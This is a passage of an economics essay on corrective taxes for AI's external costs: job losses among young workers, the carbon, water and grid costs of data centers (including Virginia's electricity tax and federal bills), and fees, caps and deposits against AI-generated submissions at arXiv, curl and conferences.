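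The clearest sign of an effect is among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford compared payroll records for people aged 22 to 25 in jobs more and less exposed to AI. By June 2026, employment in the highly exposed jobs was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in the less exposed ones. The gap had been 15% in July 2025, according to the Greek news site Newsit's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. The gap came mostly from less hiring, not more layoffs, and experienced workers showed no similar gap.

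The Stanford researchers don't claim that AI caused all of this. InfoCom's *Stanford* (2026) explains that the gap narrows once they account for education, and that some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used. But the gap remains when they exclude technology companies, and it kept growing long after interest rates had peaked.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at unemployment instead and found no significant rise among recent US graduates in the summer of 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. Both results can be true if young people who don't get the exposed jobs find other ones. In that case, much of the harm to outsiders disappears, though these young people may still earn less.

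People who lose jobs that are highly exposed to AI may find it harder to get new work. Goldman Sachs found that workers who had lost such jobs since 2025 searched about a month longer than other laid-off workers. They were also about 10 percentage points more likely to be out of work a year later, according to UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after loss of AI-vulnerable jobs*. For the $50,000 support agent, an extra month without pay costs about $4,200, which is small next to the $35,000 a year the company saves. People still out of work after a year are the bigger concern.

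The chance of finding new work also varies with age. Among all Americans laid off from jobs they had held for at least three years, 72.9% of those aged 25 to 54 were working again by January 2026, compared with 57.3% of those aged 55 to 64. If these percentages were used as the share of pay recovered in the Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas example, the tax would be about $12 per task for the younger group and $19 for the older one. The percentages are only a rough substitute for recovered pay, since many people take a pay cut in their new job and some of those without one receive benefits.

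Douglas Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, told the Harvard Gazette that AI's effects on jobs so far have very little predictive power. He expects significant job losses over the next couple of decades, but thinks most of the people affected will find new work. In one scenario he has studied with two colleagues, 3 million Americans, about 2% of the labor force, are out of work because of AI at any given time.

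A government could prepare by passing a tax with a rate of zero and raising the rate if re-employment got worse. The trigger should be based on how workers laid off from AI-exposed jobs compare with other laid-off workers, a comparison Goldman Sachs has made. An ordinary recession hurts both groups, so it would be less likely to set off this trigger than one based on the unemployment rate.

### What counts as an automated task

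To collect the tax, the government has to know how many tasks each firm has automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas are fairly optimistic that it can find out, because it can demand payroll and purchasing records that a firm's rivals never see. They also argue that the rate needn't be exact. In their example, a tax of $20 instead of $31.50 would still recover about 87% of the profit that firms lose by automating too much.

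Deciding what to tax is harder than setting the rate. Suppose a company with ten support agents starts using AI to draft their replies. It could lay off four agents, wait for four to leave and not replace them, or keep all ten and answer more customers. The AI does the same kind of work in each case. Now suppose a new competitor opens with six agents and the same AI, without ever having replaced anyone. A tax on staff cuts would miss the competitor, while a tax on AI use, such as one on compute or tokens, would charge the first company even if it kept all ten agents.

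Asking companies why they laid people off won't work either. Critics already accuse some of "AI-washing", or blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Under a tax, companies would have the opposite incentive and would blame other causes. Goldman Sachs had no direct data on the causes of layoffs, so it treated the 30% of laid-off workers with the highest scores for AI exposure and similar factors as likely AI cases. This is a sensible way to estimate an average across 15,000 workers, but no company would accept a tax bill for a particular job on that basis.

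Even when a layoff is proven to be linked to AI, the AI may not have taken over the worker's tasks. Brault and colleagues find that AI can also reduce demand for labor in the short run just by making workers more productive, because fewer people can then do the same work.

Physical machines are easier to tax than software because an inspector can count self-checkout machines, but not the parts of several jobs that a chatbot has taken over. Beraja and Zorzi note that Nevada has an excise tax on autonomous vehicles and that legislators in Geneva have proposed one on automated cashiers.

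A charge on every layoff would avoid having to decide which ones AI caused. US employers already pay higher payroll taxes after some kinds of layoffs. But the charge would not cover reduced hiring, which seems to be the main way AI is affecting young workers. It could also make employers more reluctant to hire.

Cutting the tax on labor also encourages hiring, and it doesn't require a definition of automation. In the earlier example, AI costing $50,000 replaced a worker who took home $42,000. If the tax fell from 30% to 15% of the employer's cost, the employer could provide the same take-home pay for about $49,400, so the worker would keep the job. The government would have to replace the lost revenue, and Acemoglu and colleagues' estimates suggest that it could do so partly by taxing capital more.

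## Pricing the electricity, emissions and water of data centers

The external costs of data centers are easier to price than AI's other external costs, though the harm from a kilowatt-hour depends on which power plant supplied it.

Bornstein and Bedi report that in 2025 the International Energy Agency projected that the world's data centers would more than double their electricity use by 2030, to nearly 1,000 billion kilowatt-hours a year. The agency expected their water use to more than double too, to 1,200 billion liters. In the United States, it expected data center emissions to grow by 70% over a decade, to between 3.3% and 4.5% of the country's carbon dioxide from burning fuel.

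### The carbon cost of a 100-megawatt site

A data center that draws 100 megawatts around the clock uses 876,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year. At $80 per MWh, roughly what American industrial customers have paid in recent years, that electricity costs about $70 million.

A corrective tax should reflect marginal emissions, which come from the power plants that run more because the data center is there. In a region with many dams, average emissions may be close to zero, but if the dams already produce all they can, a gas or coal plant has to supply the extra power. A modern gas plant emits about 0.4 metric tons of carbon dioxide per MWh, and a coal plant emits about 1 metric ton.

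The social cost of carbon is the estimated harm to the world from one more ton of carbon dioxide. The Biden administration used an interim value of $51 a ton in 2021. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency raised this to $190 in 2023, partly because it gave more weight to harm in the distant future.

| Extra power comes from | Social cost of carbon | Harm per year | Harm per MWh | Share of the $80 power price |
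|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | $51 | $18 million | $20 | 26% |
| Gas | $190 | $67 million | $76 | 95% |
| Coal | $51 | $45 million | $51 | 64% |
| Coal | $190 | $166 million | $190 | 238% |

The highest figure is about nine times the lowest, a far narrower range than the one for catastrophic risk. A government could also choose a much lower value. The first Trump administration used about $1 to $7 a ton, largely because it counted only harm within the United States. At $7 a ton, the site would owe less than $3 per MWh if it ran on gas.

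Marginal emissions also change from hour to hour. At noon on a sunny day, a grid may have more solar power than it can use, so an extra MWh of demand causes almost no emissions. Over the life of a data center, though, emissions depend more on which plants utilities build or keep open because of it.

### Why the charge should cover every user

A ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm whether a data center or an aluminum smelter caused it. The best charge is therefore one on the power plant's emissions. The plant passes the cost on in its prices, which gives every customer a reason to use less power from dirty plants and gives clean plants an advantage over dirty ones.

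A tax on data centers' electricity lacks most of the advantages of a carbon price. Suppose a 100-megawatt data center could buy power from a new wind farm for $10 per MWh more than it pays now. If its current power came from gas, a carbon price of $51 a ton would add $20 per MWh to its bill, so it would switch to wind. A flat electricity tax would be the same for wind and gas, so the data center would stay with gas. And if cutting a ton of emissions cost a cement plant $20 and the data center $100, a tax on data centers alone would give the cement plant no reason to make the cheaper cut.

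The International Monetary Fund's *Carbon Emissions from AI and Crypto Are Surging* (2024) puts the rate of such a tax on data centers at 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 5.2 cents with the cost of local air pollution included. The rates for cryptocurrency mining are higher, at 4.7 and 8.9 cents, because data centers tend to be in places with cleaner electricity. The tax on data centers could raise as much as $18 billion a year worldwide. The 100-megawatt site would owe $28 million a year at 3.2 cents and $46 million at 5.2 cents.

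These rates fall between the low and high figures for gas in the table, but the IMF economists were looking for a tax that would bring emissions into line with global goals. They put the carbon price needed to limit warming to 2 degrees at $85 a ton by 2030. Their method is closer to Baumol and Oates's approach of choosing a target and finding a charge that meets it than to estimating the harm.

The IMF economists say that a broad carbon price, coordinated across countries, would be better, and they propose the electricity tax in case there isn't one. Bornstein and Bedi object that the tax would unfairly penalize data centers that run on clean power. The IMF economists' proposal would partly address this by giving credits to data centers that contract directly with zero-emission plants. The credits should apply only to new clean supply. If a data center buys the output of an old dam, the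 dam's former customers have to get their power elsewhere, and total emissions may not fall.

A tax on data centers alone is defensible if lawmakers won't pass a broader carbon price, the rate is no higher than the harm, and few sites would respond by moving somewhere just as dirty. It is harder to defend if it replaces a carbon price that lawmakers would otherwise have passed.

### Where a carbon market already exists

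The European Union caps the total emissions of its power plants and large factories and makes them hold a permit for each ton. If the cap is fixed, a new data center can't raise total emissions. Supplying the 100-megawatt site with gas power would require permits for about 350,000 tons a year, and the higher permit price would lead other firms to cut their emissions by the same amount. A special carbon tax on data centers would then make permits cheaper for everyone else without reducing total emissions.

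Real caps are less rigid. The EU cancels some permits when the surplus is large, and the northeastern American states that cap power plant emissions release extra permits when the price gets high. China's national market has mostly tied permits to output, so it hasn't capped total emissions. In these places, a new data center can still raise emissions, and some charge may be justified.

A carbon tax is simpler to account for. If power plants already pay $30 per ton of carbon dioxide and each ton does $51 of harm, the data center should pay only the remaining $21 per ton, or about $8 per MWh of gas-fired electricity.

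### Local air pollution

Carbon markets don't price the soot and nitrogen oxides that make people ill near power plants. The difference between the IMF's two rates is 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, which would be $17.5 million a year for the 100-megawatt site. That is an average, and a coal plant upwind of a city does much more damage per megawatt-hour than a gas plant in the desert.

Most large data centers also keep diesel generators for power cuts and run them regularly to test them, which pollutes the air nearby. In June 2026, a Virginia Senate committee proposed a tiered fee on these generators, linked to capacity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026). The legislature chose the electricity tax instead. The fee would have targeted this pollution more directly than a tax on all electricity, but it would not have varied with how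 much the generators ran. A charge on measured exhaust, with a higher rate in densely populated areas, would reward operators for testing less often, fitting filters or replacing diesel with batteries.

### Water in dry places

Many data centers cool their servers by evaporating water. This imposes an external cost if the water is scarce and the data center pays less than the water is worth to other users. Utilities usually charge for pumping, treating and delivering water, but not for its scarcity.

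If the 100-megawatt site evaporates 1 liter of water per kilowatt-hour, it uses 876 million liters a year, or about 710 acre-feet (an acre-foot would cover an acre of land a foot deep). Pricing this water requires a shadow price, meaning the value of the water in its best other use. Most places don't have a published one, but California has a water market in which farms and cities trade. An index of prices there was about $500 per acre-foot when futures trading began in December 2020, and it passed $1,000 in the drought of 2022.

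At $500, the site's water is worth about $355,000 a year, or 41 cents per MWh. At $1,000, it is worth $710,000, or 81 cents per MWh. Even at the drought price, the water's value per MWh is a twenty-fifth of the lowest carbon figure in the table. If the site already pays something for scarcity, the tax should be lower still.

About 100 bills and resolutions in nearly 40 states dealt with data center water use and related planning in 2025 and 2026, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Draft bills take aim at water, electricity and impact funds* (2026). A draft Wyoming bill would limit the largest sites to an average of 0.2 liters of water per kilowatt-hour. A legislative committee decided not to sponsor it, but its author can still introduce it in January 2027.

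A limit like this can cost more than the water is worth. Sealed cooling systems save water but often need more electricity. Suppose cutting water use from 1 liter per kWh to 0.2 raises the site's electricity use by 5%. For every MWh the site used before, the extra power costs about $5, including the carbon from gas power valued at $51 a ton, while the saved water is worth 65 cents at the drought price. The switch would make sense only if water were worth more than about $7,700 per acre-foot.

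Water could be worth that much in a basin where one more large user would dry up the neighbors' wells. There, the harm rises steeply once pumping passes a certain level, so a cap on withdrawals would work better than a tax, for the reason Weitzman gave in comparing the two. The cap should cover farms as well as data centers, because a liter pumped for alfalfa lowers the water table just as much.

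### Grid costs and higher power prices

Residential electricity prices in the United States have risen more than 10% since 2024, according to Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026). Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School told Wyoming Public Media that data centers can raise other people's bills by adding to demand or by leading utilities to build infrastructure and spread the cost over everyone.

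The effect of extra demand on electricity prices is pecuniary, like higher rents near a new data center. Suppose a new site raises the wholesale price by $1 per MWh in a region where other customers use 50 million MWh a year. Those customers lose $50 million a year, but the owners of existing power plants gain the same amount, so the higher price alone doesn't justify a corrective tax. The case for intervention is stronger if slow permits or flawed market rules keep new plants from being built, but fixing the permit process or the rules would then be a better remedy than a tax.

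Spreading the cost of infrastructure built for one data center over all customers is a flaw in utility regulation. Suppose a utility spends $200 million on lines and substations for one data center, and regulators divide the bill among all customers in proportion to their electricity use. If the site uses 5% of the power, it pays $10 million and other customers pay $190 million. The developer may then go ahead with a site that isn't worth what it costs to connect. Regulators could correct this with a tax of $190 million, but charging the developer the full $200 million is simpler.

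On July 9, 2025, Ohio's utility regulator ordered AEP Ohio, an electric utility, to adopt special terms for new data centers above 25 megawatts. For up to 12 years, these data centers must pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity, even if they use less, Power Magazine reports. A data center that contracts for 100 megawatts and uses only 60 must therefore pay for 85. The minimum under the old terms was 65%, according to the law firm Vorys.

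The charge tracks the harm well because it is based on the capacity that customers reserve, and the utility builds for that capacity. It also gives developers a reason not to reserve power for sites they may never build. But power lines can last 40 years or more, so other customers could still have to pay for them if a data center closes in year 13. The charge also doesn't address emissions or the effect of demand on market prices. Faivre and Cen report that AEP Ohio told households to expect a $27 increase in their bills in June 2025, partly because of data center demand. The new terms wouldn't have prevented any part of that increase that came from market prices.

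Manufacturers opposed the plan. Their expert witness testified that it could create several billion dollars of new costs for customers, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025). The association also notes that AEP told investors contractual minimums were raising its revenue. Data centers pay for the lines through this revenue, so an increase isn't a problem in itself. But a utility that earns a return on what it builds may build too much once its customers have to pay however much power they use, so regulators still need to check whether each project is necessary.

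In November 2026, the US Senate voted 62 to 33 for a bill that would have federal energy regulators make data centers above 20 megawatts pay more of their grid costs, according to TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs*. The House has not yet acted. The bill would also loosen environmental reviews and remove permit requirements for some oil and gas drilling, so it could reduce the costs that data centers shift to other customers but increase pollution.

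### Virginia's electricity tax

Virginia was the first state to tax the electricity that data centers use. The tax is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 1, 2026, to June 30, 2028 (Wingfield 2026, *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*). The 100-megawatt site would pay $9.6 million a year. The rate equals $11 per MWh, about half the carbon cost of gas power at $51 a ton, not counting local pollution.

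The Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) applies the same rate to electricity from the grid and electricity that a site generates itself. Covering on-site generation prevents operators from avoiding the tax by producing their own power. But Haner complains in *Data Centers Will Pay Same Tax on Solar Power as on Coal* that a site with its own solar panels pays as much tax per kilowatt-hour as one that runs on coal. The tax rewards operators for using less electricity, but not for using cleaner electricity or for using it when the grid has plenty to spare.

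A limit on revenue weakens the tax further. The state keeps at most $600 million a year and refunds the rest to data centers in proportion to what they paid. The limit takes effect once they use about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If they used 60 billion, they would pay $660 million and get back $60 million, which lowers the effective rate to 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. At 109 billion the rate would be only 0.55 cents, even though a corrective tax's rate shouldn't fall as the total harm grows.

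Virginia still exempts qualifying data center equipment from sales tax. Bloomberg Law puts the exemption's value at nearly $2 billion in fiscal 2025, while Fitzgerald's *Data center tax breaks are on the chopping block in some states* gives about $1.6 billion a year. Either figure is far more than the $600 million the state takes back from the industry. If the 100-megawatt site buys $2 billion of servers every five years, an exemption from a 6% sales tax saves it $24 million a year, two and a half times its electricity tax.

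The electricity tax still gives existing data centers a reason to save power, even though the exemption makes it cheaper to build new ones and replace servers. But a state that wanted fewer data centers, or wanted them to cover their costs, would start by ending the exemption.

### Federal proposals on electricity

In May 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren called for a federal tax on data centers' energy use (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren for TIME*, 2026). Jacobs reports that she gave no rate but wants larger data centers to pay more. A flat tax per kilowatt-hour would already have that effect, since larger data centers use more electricity. Charging large sites a higher rate would make sense for grid costs if they need more new lines per megawatt. It wouldn't make sense for emissions, because a kilowatt-hour from the same plant causes the same pollution whoever uses it.

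The House bill for a tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour has the same strengths and weaknesses as Virginia's tax. Its sponsor, Representative Andrea Salinas, expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. It would cover data centers with more than 1 megawatt of capacity. (As a stand-in for training compute, either tax would be poor, because data centers also use electricity to run finished models and ordinary websites.)

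### Why gross receipts are the wrong base

Senator Ron Wyden's proposal would tax data center operators' gross receipts, meaning everything they earn before subtracting costs, rather than their electricity, water or emissions. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) describes this tax and puts its rate in the low single digits. Wyden released draft legislation on October 23, but Mayer Brown reports that the rate is still undecided and would be higher for data centers that the largest cloud companies use.

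If a coal-powered site and a solar-powered site each earned $220 million, each would owe $6.6 million under a 3% tax. A site that bought more efficient chips and earned more from each kilowatt-hour would pay more tax for the same pollution. The staff would also tax services that data centers in space sell to American customers, though these would use no local water or grid power.

The rules against tax avoidance could make the incentive worse. A company that uses its own data center has no outside sales to tax, so the staff would estimate minimum receipts from the site's costs plus a profit markup. Those costs include equipment, wages and electricity, so electricity does enter the tax base for some sites. But the costs might also include batteries that replaced diesel generators, in which case an operator could owe more tax because it spent money on reducing its pollution.

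The white paper justifies the tax partly by higher energy prices and scarce water, but the tax would give operators little reason to reduce either problem. Wyden's staff want it mainly for its revenue, however, so it would be unfair to judge it only as a corrective tax.

Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson object to the receipts tax on other grounds in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, an analysis for the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favors simple, neutral taxes. By their figures, a 4% tax would take 40% of the profit of a firm with a 10% profit margin, and twice the profit of a firm with a 2% margin. They also argue that existing taxes on profits, capital gains and property will capture much of the gain from AI.

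*Senator Wyden's AI Tax* (Michel, 2026) applies a 3% rate to a model site with $220 million of revenue and a 15% profit margin. Total taxes would rise from 80% to 100% of profit in Santa Clara County, California, and from 24% to 44% in Charlotte, North Carolina. If the margin were 10%, total taxes would exceed profit in four of the 12 places compared.

This is a strong argument against taxing receipts, because such a tax falls hardest on the least profitable sites whether or not they do any harm. But it is weak against a tax on emissions, because closing a data center is efficient if its profits can't cover the damage from its pollution.

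### Warner's bill and the federal tax breaks

Senator Mark Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in July, would remove a tax break instead of adding a tax. Under bonus depreciation, a company can deduct the full cost of equipment in the year it starts using it. The bill would end this deduction for structures that use at least 20% of their space or capacity for AI, unless they earn a Gold or Platinum rating under LEED, a green building standard.

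Losing the break mostly changes when a company pays tax. On $1 billion of servers, a full deduction at the 21% corporate tax rate saves $210 million immediately. If the company had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would still save $210 million, but at an 8% interest rate the delay would cost it about $29 million. Lautz and colleagues estimate that the bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, but their annual revenue figures turn negative from 2034, as companies claim the delayed deductions.

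The cost of equipment is a poor measure of harm, and the LEED exemption only partly corrects for this. The exemption may well lead some operators to build more efficient sites. But a site that just misses Gold gets no exemption, and one that has reached Gold gets no further tax advantage from polluting less.

The bill's disclosure rules are more useful, because they would give a government most of the information it needs to tax emissions and scarce water directly. Data centers of 25 megawatts or more would have to report their monthly water and electricity use, the source of the water, their greenhouse gas emissions, and the hours and emissions of their backup power. An operator that knowingly failed to report could face a penalty of up to $100,000 a day. The government would still need to estimate marginal emissions from grid data.

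Both sides want to end at least some special treatment. Wyden's draft would deny data centers bonus depreciation, the research credit, Opportunity Zone tax benefits for investing in poor areas, and some benefits for real estate investment trusts. The Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* accepts that the research credit is a subsidy and would repeal it for every firm, but defends bonus depreciation as neutral treatment of investment. It also notes that the draft would treat the same building differently depending on whether the trust that owns it trades on a stock exchange, a distinction unrelated to pollution.

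Leddy reports that Scott Lincicome, also of Cato, would start by removing all the subsidies and predicts that companies would build the data centers anyway. Wyden's staff make the same prediction about the federal tax breaks. If they are right, ending the breaks would save public money but do little to reduce emissions, so there would still be a case for pricing the pollution.

State exemptions probably influence where companies build more. At least 37 states offer data centers some incentive, according to Fitzgerald, and a state that ends its incentives may lose sites to one that keeps them. Senator Bernie Moreno's bill would offset these incentives for large AI data centers with a federal tax equal to the full value of any state or local incentive they receive.

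## Charging for synthetic content that degrades information

Generative AI has made it cheap to produce papers, articles and reports that other people have to read. If someone spends 1 cent having a model write a report, and an editor who earns $60 an hour needs ten minutes to see that it's worthless, the report imposes an external cost of $10 on the editor.

This harm is a form of congestion, like the delay that one more car causes on a busy road, and it occurs even if every sender is honest. Deliberate deception is a separate problem, and fraud and defamation law already lets courts punish lies that cheat people or ruin reputations. A charge suits congestion better than punishment does, because sending one more paper isn't wrong, even though it burdens others.

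Congestion also makes honest signals less reliable. A polished application used to be evidence of effort, but it is now weak evidence, so careful applicants find it harder to stand out. AI text also gets into the data that researchers and developers use. Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models get worse. Later work suggests that the damage is much smaller if developers keep the original human data in the training set. Developers bear part of this harm themselves, so they already have some reason to filter their data.

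Most estimates measure the volume of AI-generated text. ScienceAlert's *'AI Slop' Is Flooding Science Publishing* (2026) cites one study in which about half of new online articles were primarily AI-generated, and another in which about one in eight biomedical papers contained AI text. Neither figure measures harm, since a biologist who uses AI to correct their English may save readers time. A study in the journal Organization Science comes closer to measuring harm, finding that submissions had risen dramatically since ChatGPT's release while their quality had fallen.

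### arXiv's cap on papers

arXiv is the largest server for preprints, papers that scientists post before peer review. It received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, compared with 20,569 two years earlier, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The September papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* puts the number of volunteer moderators at between 150 and 300. If each paper took ten minutes to check, September's submissions would have needed about 6,700 hours, or 22 to 45 hours from each volunteer.

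Invented numbers can give a rough idea of one paper's external cost. Suppose everyone's time is worth $60 an hour. If a moderator spends ten minutes on the paper, that time is worth $10. If 500 people skim the daily list in the paper's field and spend five seconds on each title, the paper also takes about 42 minutes of their time, worth $42. The total is about $52, and most of it falls on readers.

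There were about 19,800 more papers in September 2026 than in September 2024. If all the extra papers were worthless, they would have cost about $1 million that month. Many were surely worth reading, and the benefit of a good paper far exceeds the few seconds of readers' time it takes. The estimate also excludes any loss of trust in the scientific record, for which nobody has a defensible dollar value.

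Since October 1, arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers per calendar month. Rejected papers count toward the limit because moderators have spent time on them too. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says a fairly small share of authors send many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time, according to The Insider. If so, a cap on each person roughly targets the authors who cause the problem.

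Despite the cap, arXiv received a record 42,152 papers in October, 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October might have been even busier without the cap, so the record doesn't prove that it failed. But the cap applies to each submitter and doesn't limit the total. If 30,000 people each send one paper a month, they could all send a second without breaking the rule. A paper also counts only against the person who uploads it, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to get around the cap by having different co-authors upload their papers.

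The cap also applies regardless of quality, so it blocks a good third paper even if it let in a bad first one. Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the pace of science to volunteers' spare time, just when researchers with AI tools can get from a question to a result in days. A fee would work better, because a researcher with a valuable third paper could pay for the ten minutes a moderator spends on it.

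### When the flood is useful

The volunteers who maintain curl, a data transfer tool used in billions of devices and programs, have received a flood of security reports. The project used to pay a bounty for real flaws, about $100,000 for 87 reports, according to Security.NL's *Curl ontving als gevolg van AI bijna alleen nog maar fake bugmeldingen* (2026). In 2025, fewer than one report in 20 was real. At the average bounty, a report with a 5% chance of being right was worth about $57 on average to its sender, and AI could write it for pennies. The bounty was in effect subsidizing false reports that wasted the maintainers' time, and curl ended it at the start of February 2026.

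The reports then got much better. By April, 15–16% described confirmed vulnerabilities and another 30% ordinary bugs, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Nödrop*. Ending the bounty may have helped, but Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, mainly credits better AI tools, and other projects that don't use the same bounty platform saw the same change (Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, 2026).

The better reports also came faster. Curl received one about every 50 hours in 2025 and one a day by April 2026. For several days in October it received about ten a day, Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Each takes hours to days to assess, according to the slides for Stenberg's talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). Even at three hours each, ten reports a day would occupy almost four people full time. In November, an Anthropic scanning service that curl had signed up for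 sent a single email listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The scanner rated 44 of them low severity, Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026).

In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg responds to the frequent advice to ignore AI reports. He says that the reports are typically accurate, and that ignoring a real flaw because AI found it would leave curl's users exposed. This seems right, so a tax on such reports could easily do more harm than good. A report that takes a maintainer a day to handle may protect millions of people. Maintainers' time is scarce, so the better remedy is to pay for more of it. Stenberg told Elektroniktidningen that curl most needs paying customers.

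Duplicates are a stronger case for a charge. When several people run the same tools and find the same flaw, every report after the first adds work but no information. Curl found a way to reduce this problem without a charge when it decided to handle reports of low and medium severity in public, starting on October 26. Anyone can now check whether someone has already reported a flaw. Secrecy protects little in these cases, since an attacker with the same tool could find the flaw the next day.

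### Why a tax on all generation misses

Suppose a magazine pays $200 for each article it accepts, and an AI-written article has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being accepted. Each submission then earns a spammer 20 cents on average. If an article costs 2 cents to generate, the spammer makes an average profit of 18 cents per submission and will send as many as possible.

A 1,500-word article is about 2,000 tokens. A tax of 50 cents per million tokens, the top of Mark Cuban's range, would add a tenth of a cent to its cost. The tax would have to be $90 per million tokens to eliminate the 18 cents. At that rate, a programmer whose AI agents used 10 million tokens a day would owe $900 a day.

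A $1 submission fee would stop the spammer. A human writer with a 1-in-20 chance of acceptance expects to earn $10 on average from submitting, so they would still send the article.

The magazine's fee works because it applies where the harm occurs. The same 2,000 tokens that waste ten minutes of an editor's time would do no harm in a private notebook. Most AI output is code, summaries and answers that go only to the person who asked for them. A tax authority can't tell from a token count where the text will go or whether it is true. A spammer could also avoid a tax on tokens by running a downloaded model at home, but would still have to pay the fee.

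### Fees, deposits and postage

A large AI conference tried a submission fee in 2026. IJCAI-ECAI's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025) charged $100 per paper but waived the fee if none of the paper's authors appeared on any other submission. An author's first paper was therefore free, but adding a second made both chargeable, for a total of $200. The conference promised to use the proceeds to support its reviewers.

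Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* reports from the program chair's closing talk that the share of papers that qualified for the waiver rose from 25% in earlier years to 40%. Authors clearly responded to the rule, though some may have done so by leaving a colleague's name off a paper. Total submissions probably didn't fall. Leiphone reports that Chinese authors sent over 4,000 papers, more than 60% of all submissions, which implies a total of roughly 6,500, while myhuiban's *Conference Information* lists 5,404 for 2025. As with arXiv's cap, the total might have been higher without the rule.

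A flat fee charges the same for a brilliant paper as for a worthless one, and it falls hardest on poor senders. Zachariah (2025), in *The Price of Peer Review?*, objects first to the flat rate of IJCAI's fee. A well-funded American laboratory would hardly notice $100, but that could be a large part of a month's income for a doctoral student in a poor country. Giving everyone one free submission, as IJCAI does, removes much of this problem, as long as the conference checks identities. Otherwise a spammer can invent a new author for every paper.

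A refundable deposit is fairer and more accurate. Suppose arXiv's moderators catch 80% of worthless papers. A worthless paper does $10 of harm in moderators' time if they catch it and the full $52 if they miss it, or $18.40 on average. If authors lost a $23 deposit whenever moderators rejected a paper, submitting a worthless one would cost them the same $18.40 on average. An honest author with a 2% chance of a mistaken rejection would expect to lose 46 cents. The forfeited money should go to someone other than arXiv, which would otherwise gain by rejecting papers.

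Deposits change behavior in other settings. Bornstein and Bedi note that Michigan's bottle deposit had a 95% return rate after one year. But requiring deposits for security reports would be risky. Since curl no longer pays a bounty, someone who found a real flaw could gain nothing by paying a deposit to report it, and might stay silent or sell the flaw to an attacker.

In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992), Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed making the sender's computer solve a small puzzle for each email, with an answer the recipient's computer can check almost instantly. The puzzle depends on the message, the recipient and the date, so a spammer can't reuse an answer. If a puzzle takes ten seconds, an ordinary user won't notice the delay, but one computer can send at most 8,640 messages a day.

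The weakness of computational puzzles is that computing is cheap. At 4 cents per hour of processor time, a ten-second puzzle costs about a hundredth of a cent, so a million messages would cost about $110. Spammers can also use hacked computers for free. Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton concluded in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004) that puzzles hard enough to stop spammers would also stop many legitimate senders. Puzzles also use electricity without giving the recipient anything, while a money deposit can compensate the recipient for lost time.

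All these charges need a gatekeeper that can refuse the content. Journals, conferences and inboxes have one, so the parties can agree on a charge by bargaining, as Coase suggested, and the state doesn't need to set a tax. Spammers who publish on their own websites don't have to get past a gatekeeper, so these charges don't apply to them.

### Bans and labels

In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers clearly show that nobody checked the AI's work, for example by citing studies that don't exist. A ban doesn't depend on the sender's wealth and, unlike the monthly cap, it rewards checking. But it misses anyone who removes the fake references from a worthless paper. ScienceAlert questions whether it is fair to ban every author of a paper when hundreds of people may have worked on it.

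Labels for AI-generated content, which China has required since September 2025, help readers filter it out. They would make a bad tax base because taxing labeled content would reward people for removing the label. The label is also a poor guide to quality, as the curl reports show. Provenance systems, in which a camera or publisher digitally signs content, rely less on the honesty of spammers. Readers can give more weight to a signed picture if they trust the signer, though an unsigned one isn't necessarily fake.

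### Taxing the advertising

Advertising pays for much of the low-quality content on the open web, so taxing digital advertising might make that content less profitable. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, in *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising* (2024), proposed a 50% tax on a company's digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year. They wanted to push platforms away from business models that depend on holding people's attention.

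The tax on advertising revenue is a poor way to reduce AI spam because it could make a news site unprofitable at a rate that leaves spam profitable. Suppose an AI-written page costs 10 cents to produce and earns 50 cents from advertising. If publishers bore the whole tax, a 10% rate would cut the page's profit from 40 cents to 35, and even a 50% rate would leave 15 cents. A news site that earns $1 million from advertising and spends $950,000 on journalism would lose money at 10%.

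A higher tax rate for advertising on worthless pages would fix this, but officials would have to decide which pages are worthless. US courts would probably block such a tax. In *Minneapolis Star* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink, and in *Arkansas Writers' Project* (1987), it struck down a sales tax that exempted some magazines because of their subjects. A general tax on tokens would be easier to defend in court, but it has the faults described above.

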